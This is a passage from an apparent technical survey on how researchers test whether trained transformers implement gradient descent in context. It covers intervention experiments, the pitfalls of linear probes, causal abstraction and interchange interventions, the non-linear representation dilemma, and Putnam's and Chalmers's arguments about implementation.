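This experiment provides stronger evidence than the probes do about where in the network the regression happens. But it doesn't identify the algorithm, because any good regression method in the upper layers would produce the same result.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, studied how a network responds to errors in its iterates. Their one-layer transformer writes out its GD estimates as tokens, like that of Huang and colleagues. They proved that in the trained network, the derivative of each new estimate with respect to the previous one approaches

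I − (η/n)XXᵀ.

The examples are columns, so XXᵀ is the matrix S, and this is the factor I − aS that gradient descent predicts. In numerical tests with 20 examples of 10 numbers each, the loss still approached zero when small random noise was added, and more steps made it lower.

The analysis extends to labels that are the square of a linear function. A transformer with three attention heads can perform gradient descent exactly on this problem, but the factor then depends on the current estimate. The same edit can therefore have different effects at different points in the run, so a researcher can't predict its effect from S alone.

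These results show that a trained network can respond to a wrong iterate as GD would. However, the training data included the true GD iterates, and the iterates were visible tokens, so nobody had to find them inside the network. The noise test measured the overall loss and did not check whether the response along each eigenvector matched the prediction. The results leave open whether a network like Garg and colleagues', which learned only from final answers and processes the prompt in a single pass, would respond the same way.

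### Interventions on other iterative computations

#### Planning in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, intervened more directly on an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent is a three-layer recurrent network that repeats its computation three times before each move. Nobody gave it an explicit model of the game or a search procedure.

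Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Together, the decoded directions formed routes across the board. The predictions became more accurate when the agent had extra time before moving, as they would if the agent were refining a plan.

They then built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the agent in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. The agent normally took the short route. To make it take the long one, they added a probe's vector for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and a vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

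| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The decoded routes therefore influence what the agent does, and in Bush and colleagues' examples the edits also changed the rest of the decoded plan. The edits need to be compared with a baseline because disturbing the agent with random vectors was sometimes enough to make it take the other route.

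This is still weaker than the overwrite-and-continue test would be for regression. Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edit at every step, so the agent had no chance to correct it. They also had no exact algorithm to restart from the edited plan. They describe the planning as similar to a search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, but they base this description on inspecting examples. The edits show that the plan matters, but not which rule updates it.

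#### Climbing a tree

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a given goal. It solved 99.7 per cent of new trees. They proposed that the network starts at the goal and moves up one level in each layer after the first, so it can climb five levels.

If this hypothesis is right, the attention output in layer 3 should contain only the node two levels above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore replaced that output with the output from a different tree that had the same node in that position. They did the same for the other layers. On paths of up to five steps, the network kept almost all of its performance, so the other differences between the trees hardly mattered.

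Here the hypothesis predicted that an edit would have no effect. This prediction could have failed if the output had contained other information the network needed. But a network that ignored the output altogether would also pass this test, so a complementary test is needed to write in a different node and check that later layers climb from there.

Longer paths need more steps than the network has layers. Brinkmann and colleagues found that on these paths the network climbs from several nodes at once, storing partial paths at otherwise unused positions in the sequence. When they overwrote those positions after layer 4, predictions didn't change on paths of up to four steps and hardly changed at five, but changed significantly on longer ones. A researcher who had tested only short paths would have concluded that the stored partial paths were useless. Regression experiments have the same problem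 if all the prompts are easy enough for the last few layers to repair any edit.

#### Tracking a sequence of changes

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow objects through a series of rearrangements. Before intervening on the models, they worked out what several algorithms would predict for the intervention. They then took two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement and ran the model on one, replacing its activations at one layer, for all positions up to a chosen point, with those from the other. They measured how far this moved the prediction towards the other sequence's answer.

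If a model applies one rearrangement per layer, the number of positions that matter grows steadily with depth. If it combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the pairs, that number grows exponentially. Li, Guo and Andreas found that the models consistently learned either the pairwise method or a version that first uses a shortcut to rule out some answers. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

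This result is a warning for regression because the most natural reading of the layers was wrong. The pairwise method stores the combined effect of longer and longer stretches of the sequence, rather than the arrangement of the objects after each step. That combined effect can be applied to any starting arrangement. Similarly, iterative Newton carries a matrix that can be applied to any labels, and a researcher who looked only for successive weight vectors would miss it.

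#### Swapping whole states

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) describes an experimental design for looped transformers that is very similar to overwrite-and-continue. The researcher replaces the residual vector at one position with a vector from another pass or another example. If the new vector represents state e and the recipient's next operation is r, the next state should be r(e). According to the paper, replacing a whole vector may also transfer other information, such as how far the computation has progressed. In regression, the swap could transfer both the estimate and the step number, which would matter if the step size varied between steps.

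One safeguard is to use two inputs that differ in a single controlled way. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) does this by changing one symbol of a sequence so that one running count changes by 2 and the other tracked quantities stay the same. It also checks that reinserting an activation's original value leaves the prediction unchanged, which would catch many programming errors.

### Probe directions that decode but do not steer

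A researcher may edit the wrong direction even when a probe reads the estimate accurately. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace this to how researchers usually fit linear probes. If we describe the activations by their uncorrelated main directions of variation, the weight that an OLS probe gives to a direction is

covariance with the target / variance of the direction.

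A probe can give a large weight to a direction in which the activations hardly vary. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. The probe gives them weights of 0.5 and 10. If we edit the activations along the probe's weight vector, nearly all of the change is along the second direction, which later layers may ignore.

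Ridge regression adds a constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01, and nearly all of the edit goes into the first direction.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on a small transformer and on Llama-2-7B, a language model. The small transformer predicts a random process with three hidden states, so the correct output for any set of beliefs about those states is known exactly. For Llama, they used the birth years of famous people. They chose the ridge constant that made interventions work best and compared both probes with distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by optimizing the effects of interventions.

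| Network | Method | Decoding error | Intervention error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | OLS probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Small transformer | Ridge probe | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Small transformer | Alignment search | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The OLS probes decoded best but had almost no effect when used for steering. On Llama, the intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Testing a probe on held-out sequences doesn't always reveal this problem. In the small transformer, the OLS probe decoded them about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe.

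In practice, researchers can choose the probe by how well it steers the network. Alignment search found directions within about 30 degrees of the ridge directions and nearly perpendicular to the OLS directions. But Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge constant and measured its success on the same data, and even the best direction in Llama only halved the error. In a regression network, the researcher should choose the direction on one set of prompts and test its predictions on prompts with different eigenvalues.

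These findings bear on probes like those of Akyürek and colleagues, which were trained to decode a quantity rather than to control it. If an edit along such a probe's direction had no effect, the problem might be the probe rather than the proposed algorithm.

### Information spread over many positions

An edit at one position can also fail because other positions hold the same information. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of a simple task, such as writing a word in capitals. They could identify the task perfectly from the activations at the last example token. Yet when they replaced those activations with average activations from another task, the model never switched tasks, whichever of its 28 layers they edited. It also remained fully accurate when they set those activations to zero at a middle layer.

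Replacing the activations of all the example tokens at layer 8 had a very different effect. When activations from the capitals task were inserted into prompts for repeating a word, the model wrote the word in capitals in 48 of 50 trials.

That pair of tasks was unusually favourable, though. When Cheng and Zhang edited only the output tokens of the examples, the intervention worked 16.7 per cent of the time on average across 56 pairs, and only seven pairs reached 50 per cent. On the favourable pair, activations in shuffled positions still worked 55 per cent of the time, which means that much of the effect there did not depend on the position of each activation. The model seems to have picked up the format of the answers more than the task itself. For example, the effect disappeared when the two tasks differed only in whether a full stop followed the capitalized word.

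It still matters whether an intervention edits one position or all of them. A GD network that stores residuals spreads its estimate over all the examples, and changing one residual is the same as changing one label. In a prompt with 40 examples, this usually has only a small effect on the answer.

### Activations outside their normal range

Large edits can break a network in uninformative ways. For example, in a network with layer normalization, a large addition to an activation vector shrinks all the other information in it. A wrong answer may then reflect this damage rather than the algorithm's response to a new estimate.

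Emneby and colleagues reduce the risk in Llama by copying only values that another prompt, the donor, produces. In regression, the donor can have the same inputs as the original prompt but different labels. If the donor's hidden weights are (2, 0), its estimate after four GD steps is (1.875, 0). If we copy this estimate into the original prompt, whose solution is (1, 1), the last four steps should take it to about (1.055, 0.344), and the answer should be 1.399. Without the edit, the original prompt gives 1.566 and the donor gives 1.992. Because 1.399 is below both, a network that merely mixed the two answers would not produce it.

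The same pair of prompts provides a test for iterative Newton. Mₖ depends only on the inputs, so exchanging it between these prompts should have no effect, but exchanging it between prompts with different inputs should have an effect.

Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that an intervention can activate pathways the network never uses, even when the value along the edited direction stays within its natural range. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first follows the estimate, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, but it is always 0 on ordinary prompts. A researcher replaces the diagonal component of the activation (1, 0) with that of (3, 0), which gives (2, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the diagonal direction carries the estimate.

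In their reply, Wu and colleagues argued that intuitively good explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how researchers had trained and evaluated the directions. If they are right, a direction that fits the definition isn't necessarily wrong.

For regression, I think the dispute matters less if researchers test exact predictions. A dormant pathway might change the output, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce an error to 0.0625 in one direction and 0.656 in another, or to expect these values to change with the eigenvalues of new prompts. Researchers should still check that the whole edited activation vector resembles vectors from ordinary prompts.

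### Positive controls

An edit can fail for many reasons, so researchers should first test their method on a positive control, a network known to run the algorithm, such as a transformer with the weights of the GD construction. They can rotate its activations so that the location of the residuals is no longer obvious, then apply the full procedure, from fitting the probe to comparing predictions. If the procedure doesn't recover shares such as 0.0625 and 0.656 in this network, a null result in a trained network is very weak evidence that the trained network doesn't run the algorithm.

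The Newton construction should be a second control, where the procedure should show that editing the decoded weights has no effect but editing M at every position has one. A third network should contain a closed-form solver that writes the GD iterates into successive layers without using them. This negative control tests whether the procedure gives a false positive for GD whenever a probe can decode the GD iterates.

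Constructed networks are cleaner than trained ones, so success on them doesn't guarantee success on a softmax transformer. Some trained networks can provide an intermediate test. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a network that applied one linear attention layer ten times, and found that it behaved very much like GD++ on ordinary prompts and outside the training range. A 12-layer network with feed-forward parts and separate weights for each layer also closely resembled GD++. The token-writing networks of Li, Duan and colleagues are another option, because researchers can see each iterate and know which update the network learned.

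The controls also show how large an effect to expect. Researchers can add noise to a constructed network until its predictions are as inaccurate as the trained network's, then repeat the edits. If the noise makes it impossible to distinguish GD from Newton's method in the constructed networks, they need to use larger edits, later layers or prompts with smaller eigenvalues before testing the trained one.

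## Causal abstraction as a criterion, and its limits

An intervention experiment tests one variable of an algorithm at one place in a network. Causal abstraction turns such tests into a definition of implementation, under which a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network and the matching interventions on the algorithm always have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks run. The definition relies on a map between parts of the network and variables of the algorithm, and if researchers may choose any map, almost every network satisfies the definition.

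### Variables, alignments and interchange interventions

The theory describes both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with an algorithm for logical AND. Its variable V₁ copies the first input, V₂ copies the second, and the output is true when both are true. A small network does the same job with two hidden neurons,

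h₁ = 0.940x₁ − 0.342x₂ and h₂ = 0.342x₁ + 0.940x₂,

where each input is 1 for true and 0 for false. The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

An alignment gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons and a function τ that translates their activations into a value of the variable. Some neurons may be left over. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if two routes always lead to the same place. On one route, a researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result. On the other, the researcher first translates the input and the intervention, then runs the algorithm. In symbols,

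τ(Nᵢ(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x))

for every input x and every intervention i that the alignment can translate, where N is the network and A the algorithm.

Researchers test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace the activations aligned with one variable with those from another input, the source. Suppose we align V₁ with h₁ and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, V₁ becomes true, V₂ is already true, and the output changes to "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.598 and h₂ stays at 0.940. Their sum is 1.538, so the network still outputs "false", and the alignment fails.

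Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such exchanges on which the network and the algorithm agree. In this example, they agree on 15 of the 16 combinations of base and source, so the IIA is 94 per cent. This is only 19 percentage points higher than the 75 per cent that a network would score by always answering "false".

The alignment failed because the hidden layer is the input vector rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs. If we undo the rotation, exchange a coordinate, and then reapply the rotation, all 16 combinations agree. The network did implement the algorithm, but its variables lay along directions that no single neuron represents.

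### Learning the directions

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, finds such directions automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable, and starts with some rotation of the activations. The search rotates the base and source activations, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the network's answer with the algorithm's and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, keeping the network and the algorithm fixed.

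Geiger and colleagues tried this on a network with three layers that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, both equal or both unequal. They compared three algorithms. One computes both equalities before combining them, one computes only the left equality first, and one merely stores the first object. With 16 neurons per layer and eight assigned to each intermediate variable, the best IIA was:

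| Layer | Both equalities | Left equality | First object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Guessing scores 0.50. A search restricted to groups of whole neurons scored at most 0.60 for both equalities in the first layer, so the rotation revealed a structure that the simpler search had missed. These scores come from the data used to fit the rotation.

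A variable can align perfectly with a network's activations even when the network doesn't store that variable. In a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another, a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", aligned perfectly with a set of directions. A second rotation then split those directions almost perfectly into a part for each word, so the model had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. On a regression network, the corresponding check would be whether the directions for w₄ split into a part for S and a part for Xᵀy. If they do, the network has stored S and Xᵀy rather than the estimate computed from them.

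### Gradient descent as a chain of variables

Written as a causal model, GD is a chain

w₀ → w₁ → w₂ → … → w_K → prediction.

Each arrow between iterates stands for one GD update. S and Xᵀy also feed into every step, and the query feeds into the prediction. The simplest alignment for an eight-layer network places wₖ in some directions of the residual stream after layer k. S and Xᵀy need their own directions at every layer, because later steps use them too.

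Consider again the two-example problem, and take as the source the earlier donor prompt, which has the same inputs but the solution (2, 0). Eight steps of GD predict 1.566 for the base. If we copy one iterate from the source, the answer should become:

| Iterate copied | Predicted answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1.522 | −0.044 |
| w₂ | 1.476 | −0.089 |
| w₄ | 1.399 | −0.167 |
| w₆ | 1.432 | −0.133 |
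| w₇ | 1.592 | +0.027 |

The closed-form solver that stores the iterates without using them would output 1.566 in every row. The definition needs three additions before it can serve as a test on real networks.

IIA measures how often answers match, but two real-valued predictions almost never match exactly, so the researcher has to set an error tolerance. A loose tolerance can easily spoil the test. In the table, the closed-form solver would pass for w₁ and w₇ with a tolerance of 0.05. The tolerance must be small compared with the change that each exchange should cause, but it shouldn't be smaller than the network's error on unedited prompts. If these two limits conflict, the researcher needs other sources or queries that produce larger changes.

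The researcher also has to specify the number of GD steps per layer. *Causal Abstraction* includes an operation called marginalization, which removes a variable and connects its causes directly to its effects. Removing w₁, w₃, w₅ and w₇ leaves a chain in which each arrow stands for two GD steps, and a four-layer network could implement it. This simplification is reasonable, but removing all the iterates leaves a single arrow from prompt to prediction, which any network with the right outputs satisfies. The paper treats purely behavioural tests as abstraction to a chain of two variables. A claim that a network implements GD must therefore state which iterates remain.

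The definition of causal abstraction lets each variable have its own rule, whereas GD applies the same update with the same step size η throughout. Requiring this shared update makes the test stricter, because a step size estimated at one layer must then predict the effect of exchanges at all the others.

### Any algorithm fits if the map is unrestricted

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them. A researcher could redescribe a layer's activations with any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this freedom, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

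| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on | Inputs with arbitrary real numbers |
| Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input | Networks that discard part of the input |
| From every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible answer | Networks that can never give certain answers |
| Each variable can have its own neuron in the right order, with one to spare in every layer | Dependent chains that are longer than the network |
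| The network gives the right answer on every unedited input | Networks that do not solve the task |

Text and digital images satisfy the first assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely satisfies the second, if its activations are exact real numbers. Under the fourth assumption, a 12-layer network can't be aligned with 1,000 separate gradient descent steps unless the researcher first removes most of the iterates.

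#### How the proof works

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Suppose we want to show that a network runs gradient descent even though it doesn't. At layer 4, we need one coordinate for w₄ and one spare coordinate.

We first give every prompt a code number and choose the new coordinates so that each one alone identifies the prompt. The base prompt might become (17, 17) and the source (42, 42). This is always possible because there are more real numbers than prompts. The translation τ then takes the 42 in the first coordinate, uses it to look up the source prompt, runs four steps of GD on that prompt and outputs w₄ = (1.875, 0). τ returns the right value every time, even though the iterate was never in the network.

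Next we handle the exchanges. Copying w₄ from source to base produces the pair (42, 17), which no ordinary run produces, so we are still free to choose which activation vector it stands for. Starting from the source's w₄, we run the last four GD steps on the base's data and get 1.399. We then let (42, 17) stand for an unused activation vector that makes the remaining layers output 1.399. The third assumption guarantees enough such vectors to give every pair its own.

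The interchange intervention now succeeds by design, because the alignment map performs the entire gradient descent computation and the later layers only convert a suitable vector into the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues prove this for networks that choose among separate answers. To apply it to regression, we would round the predictions and limit the prompts to a fixed number of digits. The construction also needs coordinates of unlimited precision. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion values, which is far too few to identify every possible prompt with 40 examples of 20 inputs each, but more than enough to identify every prompt in any realistic test set.

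#### Experiments on random networks

The theorem shows that such a map exists but doesn't show that anyone could find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing flexibility. The least flexible assigned variables to individual neurons, the next used rotations, as in distributed alignment search, and the most flexible were reversible neural networks.

On the equality task, accuracy showed the familiar sharp drop in the third layer when the map was a rotation, but it was close to perfect in all three layers when the map was a reversible network. The conclusion that the network computes the equalities early and then loses them therefore depends on the kind of map. The most flexible maps also reached over 80 per cent IIA on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about equality.

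Geiger and colleagues had seen a milder form of this. Even with rotations, they could raise IIA above chance on random networks if the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer contains many accidental mechanisms to choose from.

The other task was to predict the next word in sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on language models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters. IIA reached 100 per cent on untrained models of every size. The two smallest models had not learned the task by the end of training, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them, though less accurately than before training.

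These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are also easier to achieve than an alignment with GD would be. The variable has only two values, and a random network still encodes the names and their order, so a flexible map can compute the answer from them. The equality experiments also tested a harder variable, the first object itself, which consists of four real numbers, and the IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible network, since further tests suggested that the information was present. A GD iterate is much more like this variable than like a yes-or-no equality, so a flexible map may have trouble producing a false alignment with a chain of iterates in practice, even though nothing rules it out in principle.

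### Many explanations of one small network

Causal abstraction also has problems that don't come from complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list the candidate explanations and test them one by one. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

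They searched in two directions. In the first, they enumerated every part of the network that computes XOR perfectly when the rest is removed, then looked for ways to read each remaining neuron as a logic gate. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations. The same neuron can be read as different gates depending on where the threshold is set. If its activation is 0 when no input is true, 1 when one is and 2 when both are, it computes OR with a threshold of 0.5 and AND with a threshold of 1.5.

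They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching the network for places that might implement it. There are 56 ways to write XOR with the gates and depth they allowed. They tested two of them on this network and, after discarding any alignment that was only a narrower version of another, found 159 with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

When the size of each hidden layer increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from eight to 3,700 in the second. None of the trained networks had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one alignment in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

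These counts need care because, without added noise, a network with two binary inputs has only four possible inputs. That gives 16 combinations of base and source, and many hypotheses can pass so few checks. A regression network can receive infinitely many prompts, and each exchange must produce a specific number. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but that part of the network was tiny too. They count two explanations as incompatible even when both describe the same algorithm in different parts of the network, though both may be right if the network keeps two copies of a value.

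The rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found in the second search have already passed every interchange test, so more exchanges of the same kind would not separate them. Only new inputs or stricter rules about what counts as an alignment could do that. The ambiguity between GD and iterative Newton is different. The two algorithms can produce the same estimates however we interpret the network, but interventions on their state variables can tell them apart.

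### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument in the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a limited number of states. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B each minute for seven minutes. A rock is always changing slightly, so it is in a different physical state in each of those minutes. If we call the first, third, fifth and seventh of these states "A" and the others "B", the rock passes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, exactly as the automaton does.

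Putnam's version for machines with inputs and outputs is even closer to the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. It requires the object to produce the right outputs, but Putnam held that any object that does so can be described as running any automaton with the same input-output behaviour. Claims about inner states would then add nothing to claims about behaviour, and for transformers the causal claim would reduce to the output claim. The theorem has the same consequence for any network that solves the task and meets some mild conditions.

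David Chalmers's first objection to Putnam, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), was that Putnam's labels cover only what the rock actually did. An implementation must also satisfy counterfactuals, so that the rock would have moved to B if it had been in any state labeled A. Interchange interventions test this kind of requirement because they put the network into states it would not otherwise have reached.

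Chalmers then showed that this requirement is still too weak. An object that contains a clock and a dial with enough settings can satisfy the counterfactuals for any automaton without inputs, because the clock and dial together keep a record that can be used to assign the labels. For automata with inputs, a memory of past inputs provides this record. The spare coordinate in the proof by Sutter and colleagues is such a memory, because it preserves the identity of the base prompt through every exchange and so allows the right continuation to be looked up.

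His solution was to require that the automaton's states have several parts, that each part correspond to a separate region of the object, and that the transitions hold for every combination of the parts' states. A rock doesn't meet this requirement for a complicated program, because its regions don't influence one another in the right pattern. For neural networks, the requirement amounts to giving each variable its own neurons. The rotation in distributed alignment search relaxes that rule for good reason, as the AND network showed. An unrestricted map drops the rule entirely, because any function of the whole layer can then count as a "part".

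The networks that Méloux and colleagues studied show that separate regions do not guarantee a unique answer. Chalmers did not expect one. He accepted that a system can implement several computations at once, as a computer does when it runs a word processor and an operating system, but he denied that every system implements every computation.

### Ways to restrict the map

The lookup map and the residual-storing network of von Oswald and colleagues are useful test cases for any proposed restriction. The restriction should rule out the lookup map, because all of the gradient descent happens in the map, and allow the residual-storing network, because it runs gradient descent exactly.

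#### Linear maps

Restricting maps to rotations blocks the lookup construction, because a rotation can't give each prompt a code number or choose a separate activation vector for each exchange. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant variables linearly.

In the residual-storing network, the label slot of example j holds yⱼ − wₖ·xⱼ after k layers, and the original labels are gone. To replace wₖ with the source's estimate w′ while keeping the base's labels, we would have to write yⱼ − w′·xⱼ into each slot. No fixed rotation can do this, because the estimate and the labels don't occupy separate directions. The search would therefore fail to find the chain of estimates, even though the network runs GD exactly.

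If we write the same algorithm as a chain of residuals, with r = y − Xw, the alignment needs no rotation. We can copy the source's residuals into the examples' label slots after layer 2 and leave the query's slot alone. The base's prediction had reached 0.940 by then, and the source's residuals should add 0.492 over the remaining six layers, so the final prediction should be 1.432. A failed linear search therefore counts against only one way of writing the algorithm, and researchers should try the equivalent ways before rejecting the algorithm itself.

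The conversion between estimates and residuals is not linear across prompts, since it multiplies w by the inputs. Nonlinear maps are dangerous when researchers can fit them freely, but the hypothesis fixes this one in advance, with no adjustable parameters.

Requiring linearity still leaves many directions to choose from. Emneby and colleagues' probes were all linear, but only some could steer the network. A learned direction may also work through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

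#### New inputs

A lookup map has no entries for new prompts, so testing it on fresh data should expose it. Sutter and colleagues saw this in the language task, where IIA was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. They suggest that generalization should play a central role in causal abstraction.

Whether a flexible map works on new inputs depends on the kind of input. In their other experiments, the flexible maps did generalize to held-out examples, even on random networks. A map can do this if it has learned to compute the variable itself, rather than memorized code numbers. For the GD chain, a sufficiently large neural network could read S and Xᵀy from the activations, run the GD steps internally and write a vector that leads to the right answer. Such a map might work on any new prompt from the same source.

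Prompts with new eigenvalues would be a harder test, because a learned imitation of GD is likely to be accurate only for the eigenvalues it was fitted on. The residual formula was not fitted, so it does not have this limit. If the alignment fails on the new prompts, however, the researcher still has to find out whether they are outside the range where the map works or the range where the network works.

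#### A penalty for complexity

Researchers could also accept a more complicated map only if it improves accuracy enough, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much improvement justifies the added complexity. They point out that earlier research on probes had the same problem. Researchers there tried several solutions, such as measuring how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels, or how many bits it takes to describe the probe together with its errors, but none became standard.

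On the GD chain, a fitted alignment can be much more complex than the residual alignment. Choosing 20 directions in a 256-dimensional residual stream takes 4,720 free parameters, or 37,760 if the directions are chosen separately for each of eight layers. The residual alignment has no free parameters beyond those of GD itself. A fitted alignment would have to predict far more exchanges than it has free parameters before its success was strong evidence.

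A researcher can avoid some of the difficulty by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network for comparison, and by fitting a rival algorithm to the trained one. If GD fits the trained network with a linear map but needs a deep one on the untrained network, training has produced something relevant. The largest Pythia model shows this pattern on the language task, which it began to learn around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, whereas the linear map's IIA rose roughly along with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to take this as support for linear storage but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. They also note that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may contribute part of the solution.

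#### One map for all layers

If every layer performs the same update, a researcher can require the same map for every layer. The proof by Sutter and colleagues constructs a new map for each layer, while the residual-storing network passes with the same label slots in every layer. Sharing one map across layers also reduces the number of free parameters from 37,760 to 4,720.

This rule works only in combination with a limit on the map's complexity. Activation vectors from different layers usually differ, so a single elaborate map could recognize which layer a vector comes from and apply a separate lookup table for each layer. The rule can also be too strict for ordinary transformers, whose layers have separate weights and may store the same estimate in different formats. Fu and colleagues needed a new readout at each layer of their transformer. A compromise would be to let the format change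 by a different rotation at each layer but require the same update, with the same step size, throughout.

#### Accounting for what is left over

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should also justify leaving parts of the network out of an explanation. For the GD chain, researchers can test this after the alignment has assigned directions to wₖ, S, Xᵀy and the query. Replacing the activations along the remaining directions with those from another prompt should leave the answer unchanged.

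In the lookup construction described above, the leftover coordinate holds the identity of the base prompt. Replacing it would make the map look up the wrong continuation, and the answer would change. Someone could save the construction by treating the leftover as another variable with no effect and building a new map that passes this test too. But the new map would need yet another spare coordinate and many more table entries, which makes the false explanation more complicated, while the true explanation passes the test without any additions.

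#### Several valid explanations

The remaining option is to stop requiring a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have long accepted both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets us predict and control the network, so two different explanations can both be good.

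Several descriptions of GD can be true of the same network without causing a problem. The chain of estimates, the chain of residuals and the chain with every second iterate removed are all true of the residual-storing network. They agree wherever they describe the same intervention, and a researcher can translate one into another without examining the network.

GD and the lookup map are not related in this way, because only GD predicts what happens on a prompt outside the table or when someone runs the last layer again. They agree on the exchanges used to build the map, but accepting both as valid would mean ignoring a difference that an experiment could detect. Pluralism is therefore reasonable only when no possible intervention could separate the explanations, which passing the same tests so far does not establish.
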